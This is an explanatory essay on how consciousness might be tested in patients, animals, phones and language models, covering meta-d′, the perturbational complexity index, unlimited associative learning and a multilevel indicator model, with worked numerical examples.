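People differ in how readily they say they are sure. Someone modest might report low confidence every time while knowing which answers were guesses. The difficulty of the task matters too, because a person who is guessing blindly can't tell which guesses are right. To deal with both problems, *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) recommends meta-d′, which has the same units as d′, the measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory.

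Suppose a person sees a light 1,000 times and says each time whether it is the brighter or the dimmer of two. Their d′ is 2, and they don't favour either answer, so they are right about 841 times. They also rate their confidence:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 341 |
| Wrong | 42 | 117 |

They are confident in 59 percent of their right answers and 26 percent of their wrong ones.

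An ideal observer bases both its answer and its confidence on the same internal response. With a d′ of 2, that response averages +1 for the brighter light and −1 for the dimmer, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "brighter" when the response is above zero, and is confident when the response is above +1 or below −1. In 1,000 trials, it would be confident in about 500 right answers and 23 wrong ones.

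The person's confidence is therefore less informative than it could be. Their meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would produce the person's two percentages. Here it is 1.4. At that level, the average responses are +0.7 and −0.7, and the observer matches the person by being confident beyond 0.825. If N(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, then

confident when right = N(0.7 − 0.825) / N(0.7) = 0.450 / 0.758 ≈ 59%

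confident when wrong = N(−0.7 − 0.825) / N(−0.7) = 0.064 / 0.242 ≈ 26%.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the person's metacognitive efficiency, 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. On Fleming and Lau's interpretation, the person has lost 30 percent of the evidence behind the answer by the time they judge their confidence. The measure can't show why, because extra noise and a shifting standard for what counts as "confident" would each lower it.

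Blindsight shows why meta-d′ matters to higher-order theorists. *HMeta-d* describes blindsight patients who can't tell which of their answers were right. Such a patient has a meta-d′ close to zero, although their d′ is well above zero. Damage to the brain's representations of its own states could explain why the patient lacks both this insight and visual experience.

However, the ideal observer in the example is a rule with cut-off points at −1, 0 and 1. An engineer could add a similar rule to the auto-brightness controller in a few lines of code. If its assumptions about noise were correct, the controller would have an efficiency of 1, better than the person's. A high score therefore shows that a system monitors its own accuracy, and a higher-order theorist who doesn't want to call the controller conscious has to say what else consciousness requires.

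The existing controller doesn't report confidence, but someone could test Android's reliability codes by comparing sensor readings with a laboratory light meter. The readings Android marks as more reliable should be closer to the true value.

### Measuring the brain's response to a pulse

A confidence test is useless for a patient who can't answer, and such a patient may also be unable to see, hear or follow instructions. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes a test that requires none of these abilities. The test uses the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how the cortex responds when researchers stimulate it directly.

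A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. Electrodes on the scalp then record the brain's activity for about 300 milliseconds. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* used 62 electrodes. A computer estimates where in the cortex the activity came from and builds a grid of places and times, with a 1 wherever the pulse made a statistically reliable difference and a 0 everywhere else. It then measures how well the grid compresses.

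The compression method, called Lempel-Ziv, works through the digits and starts a new piece whenever it can't continue by copying earlier ones. Take two strings of 16 digits:

0101010101010101 → 0, 1, then copying → 3 pieces

0001101001000101 → 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 → 6 pieces

The PCI is the number of pieces divided by the number expected from a random grid with the same share of ones, and it ranges from 0 to roughly 1. It is low if the response stays in one place or if the whole cortex responds in unison. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* reports that activity spreads from the stimulated site to other regions when people are awake, but stays there during non-REM sleep, when people dream less.

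In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues looked for a cut-off on the index by testing 150 people who were either healthy or brain-injured but able to communicate, and who could therefore report whether they had been conscious, after waking if necessary. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. The conscious conditions included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, which leaves people unresponsive but often gives them vivid experiences, so the index was measuring something other than responsiveness.

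The team then tested patients who couldn't communicate. Of these, 38 were in a minimally conscious state, which means they showed slight but definite signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Thirty-six of them scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of 43 patients who opened their eyes but showed no such signs. A later study, *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, found a similar pattern in a new group, with 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 unresponsive ones above the cut-off.

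Those four patients may have had experiences they couldn't express, or their results may have been false positives. It is hard to know which without a report from them. The high success rate in minimally conscious patients doesn't settle the question, because doctors already had reasons to think those patients were aware.

Researchers could measure PCI in a phone's chip by sending an electrical pulse through it instead of using a magnetic coil, but a score above 0.31 would be very weak evidence of awareness, because that cut-off comes entirely from human brains. In a good encryption circuit, changing one digit of the input changes about half the digits of the output, in a pattern that hardly compresses. Such a circuit could score highly even if its signals only travelled forwards, in which case its Φ would be zero under integrated information theory. PCI grew out of ideas close to that theory,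 but it doesn't measure Φ.

### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka wanted a sign of experience that they could look for in animals very different from people. They proposed a kind of learning so flexible that no animal could live long enough to form all the associations open to it. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five requirements, which a bee looking for food can illustrate:

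- It can learn about a combination of features, such as a blue disc with stripes and a smell of lemon, and not just about each feature separately.
- It can learn about a combination that is new to it and has no built-in meaning.
- Once the disc predicts sugar, it can learn that something else predicts the disc, and so build up a chain.
- It can connect the disc with sugar that arrives only after the disc has gone.
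- It can quickly change how it values the disc if the sugar turns bitter.

They argue indirectly that such an animal has experience. They first list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as together being enough for experience in a living thing. These include combining information and making it widely available, representing the world and one's own body, valuing things as good or bad, and telling oneself apart from everything else. They then argue that the learning requires all eight. For example, an animal that confused the effects of its own movements with outside events would learn the wrong lessons from both.

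Higher-order theorists reject the first step because they think experience also requires representing one's own mental states. Someone who thinks thermostats have experience could accept both steps and say the list goes far beyond the minimum for experience. Birch and colleagues don't dispute this last point, since they offer the learning only as a sign that experience is present, and an animal that lacks it may still have experience.

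Bees and fruit flies have shown several of the abilities in separate experiments. They can learn about new combinations of visual features and build a chain of associations between smells. They also seem able to learn across a gap in time, though a smell may linger, which would leave no gap. But Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested all the abilities together, even in rats, so their claim that bees have them all is a conjecture.

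OmniROM's auto-brightness controller can learn which brightness the user prefers, but it can't discover that darkness predicts anything else. A more advanced machine might meet all five requirements, but Birch and colleagues say this wouldn't refute their claim. The claim is about learning that evolved, and people would have designed the machine's learning. That is a fair limit on a theory about evolution, but it also means a machine's success wouldn't be evidence of experience.

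Experiments on people could refute the proposal. Birch and colleagues predict that blindsight patients can't learn in this way about things in the blind area, and that people with ordinary vision can't do so with pictures they don't consciously see. Simpler learning may still be possible without conscious experience. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear pictures they hadn't consciously seen. If someone learned a new combination across a gap in time without experiencing it, that would count against the proposal. But researchers would first have to establish that the person hadn't experienced it, and Phillips's objections to the evidence from blindsight would apply here too.

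### How a thermostat scores zero

Chandaria and colleagues try to combine many kinds of evidence without first choosing a theory. They use five levels of description, from coarse to fine: behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the living organism, and the organism together with its surroundings. Workspace and higher-order theories usually belong at the second level, integrated information theory at the third and Seth's view at the fourth. The levels have 9, 7, 7, 6 and 8 indicators respectively, 37 in total.

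For each indicator, the model uses estimates of how often it occurs in systems that have what theories at that level require and how often it occurs in systems that don't. Chandaria and colleagues count two indicators as present in the thermostat and the other 35 as absent. The thermostat adjusts its response to the situation, and it regulates something, though only room temperature.

The organism level shows how quickly absences add up. Its six indicators include regulation, having a body to act with and being at risk of dying. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the odds start out even, that regulation triples them, and that each of the five missing indicators divides them by 5. Then

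odds = 1 × 3 × (1/5)⁵ = 3/3,125 ≈ 0.001.

The model also connects the levels. By default, a system that has what one level requires has an 80 percent chance of having what the next coarser level requires, and otherwise only a 20 percent chance. The overall score is a weighted average,

score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄ + w₅P₅,

where each P is the probability that the system has what that level requires, and each w is how strongly someone believes that this is the level that matters. All five probabilities are close to zero for the thermostat, so changing the weights hardly affects its score. The figure of 0.000 is a rounded one and doesn't mean that experience in a thermostat is impossible.

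Other systems depend much more on the assumptions:

| System | Equal weights | 40% each on the first two levels | 40% each on the last two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, sceptical reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Language model, optimistic reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |

Both readings are based on the same public evidence. The optimist credits current models with most of the indicators for behaviour and computation, while the sceptic accepts little more than their ability to pass as conscious in conversation. Chandaria and colleagues chose the indicators for every example by hand to illustrate the method, and they warn against treating the range for language models as an established estimate. The table is more useful for showing what the optimist and the sceptic disagree about.

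Checking the model against a thermostat is a reasonable way to catch mistakes. If the thermostat had scored 0.6, the researchers would have looked for an error in the code or in their estimates. But the thermostat's score can't count as evidence that thermostats lack experience, because the check is based on the assumption that they do. Chalmers in 1996 would have asked why a thermostat's lack of self-monitoring or a body should count against its having a faint experience that needs neither.

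Under integrated information theory, the looped photodiode has experience whenever exactly one light input is on. Chandaria and colleagues place that theory at the level of physical cause and effect, but their model's indicators for that level include physical versions of a world model, attention and metacognition, all of which the photodiode lacks. It would probably score close to zero even for someone who put all the weight on that level. They chose indicators that suit complex minds, which helps to explain why simple devices score so low.

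Getting the easy cases right is also a weak test of the method, because counting the indicators a system has and dividing by 37 would give scores that look sensible too: 1 for a human and about 0.05 for a thermostat. The two methods differ mainly over systems such as flies and language models, where nobody knows the right answer.

### The validation problem

A test for experience can start only from people's reports. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, call the ability to report an experience the "gold standard" in the laboratory, though an imperfect one. Dreamers have experiences without reporting them at the time, and sleepwalkers may talk without experiencing anything.

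PCI shows how researchers can extend a test beyond people who can report their experiences. They began with people who could answer questions, moved on to people who could answer after waking up, and then tested patients whose behaviour gave only slight signs of awareness. At each step they had less to check the result against. For unresponsive patients, they relied on the similarity between human brains.

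Bees are only weakly similar to people. Tononi and Koch ask whether a bee navigating a maze is more like a person deciding which way to turn or a practised typist hitting the right keys without thinking. They also ask whether part of the bee's brain is more like the cerebral cortex or the cerebellum. We can't use a test that works in people to answer either question unless we know which features of the human brain matter for experience.

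Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, conclude that most existing tests are of limited use and that many of the groups that most need a test don't have one. One strategy is to find several tests that give matching results in people, try them on slightly different groups, and keep extending those that still match. This could work for a series of animals from monkeys to fish, but it seems unlikely to work for a phone, which has no close neighbours in such a series.

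It also matters whether a failed test counts as evidence. Chandaria and colleagues say that if a test can't be applied to a system, its result shouldn't raise or lower anyone's estimate. A conversation test seems not to apply to a thermostat, which can't speak. Yet their example treats all 35 missing indicators as absent.

Language models have the opposite problem, because they can produce the signs of experience too easily. Suppose a child says, "It's getting dark and I don't like it." Few children would say this if they felt nothing, so the sentence is good evidence of a feeling. A model trained on human writing has seen many sentences like it. If a model without experience would write the sentence 95 percent of the time in that situation, and a model with experience would write it just as often, then

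0.95 / 0.95 = 1,

and the sentence isn't evidence either way. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have suggested testing only machines that haven't had access to what people say about consciousness. This would remove the easy explanation, but it is difficult to do with a system that learns from human text, where people mention what they see and feel all the time.

Measuring a model's internal activity helps a little, since a model can produce convincing text without having the right internal pattern. But researchers would still need to know which patterns go with experience, and so far they can only learn that from humans and perhaps other animals.

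### Results that should change minds

The claim that the phone is aware in the functional sense is the easiest to refute. Meertens and colleagues require abilities that generalise, so they should say the phone isn't aware if it copes with the lighting in one laboratory but fails everywhere else. McCarthy's defenders should give up the claim that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to phones if people who do so are no better at predicting or repairing phones than people who don't. Neither test would have changed Searle's view, because he thought that minds depend on the causal powers of brains. To call the phone aware, he would have needed evidence that it duplicates whatever in the brain produces experience.

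Burge should take a light sensor seriously as a perceiver if it passed both halves of the constancy test and guided the behaviour of something that counts as an individual. Artiga should reconsider his view of simple signals if describing what they represent never explained anything that their chemistry left unexplained. It would challenge the view that all perception is conscious if a person used the true colour of a hidden surface to make a deliberate choice, in changing light, while every good measure showed that they had no experience of it. No experiment has clearly produced that result.

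Higher-order theorists should doubt their theory if a patient lost all ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones but still described rich visual experiences. They could reply that describing an experience already involves representing it, so a single patient might not be decisive. Supporters of global workspace theory should change their minds if people reliably reported experiences of things that their brains hadn't broadcast. Integrated information theory would lose support if experience continued unchanged after the loops the theory requires had stopped working. Any of these results would also weaken the case for the affected theory's conclusions about phones.

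Seth's view would be harder to defend if a non-living implant replaced a damaged part of the visual cortex and the patient regained the experience of seeing, not just the ability to guess correctly. He could reply that the rest of the brain was still alive, so the result would count only against the idea that every part must be alive. An animal whose nerves used only electrical signals but that could learn in all five of Ginsburg and Jablonka's ways would be a problem for Block's main candidate.

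The view that thermostats have experience is the hardest to find evidence against. Human brains seem to process much information without any experience that the person can report, which might suggest that processing information isn't enough for experience. But a defender can always say that a small part of the brain has its own experience and can't report it. If researchers found a mechanism whose loss always ended experience in people but left most other processing intact, it would be a good candidate for the crucial ingredient that Chalmers couldn't rule out. They could then check whether a thermostat has it.

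Dennett expected that an account of what the brain does would also explain why people are so sure that they have experiences. If neuroscientists completed that account and still couldn't explain that certainty, his view would have failed by its own standard.
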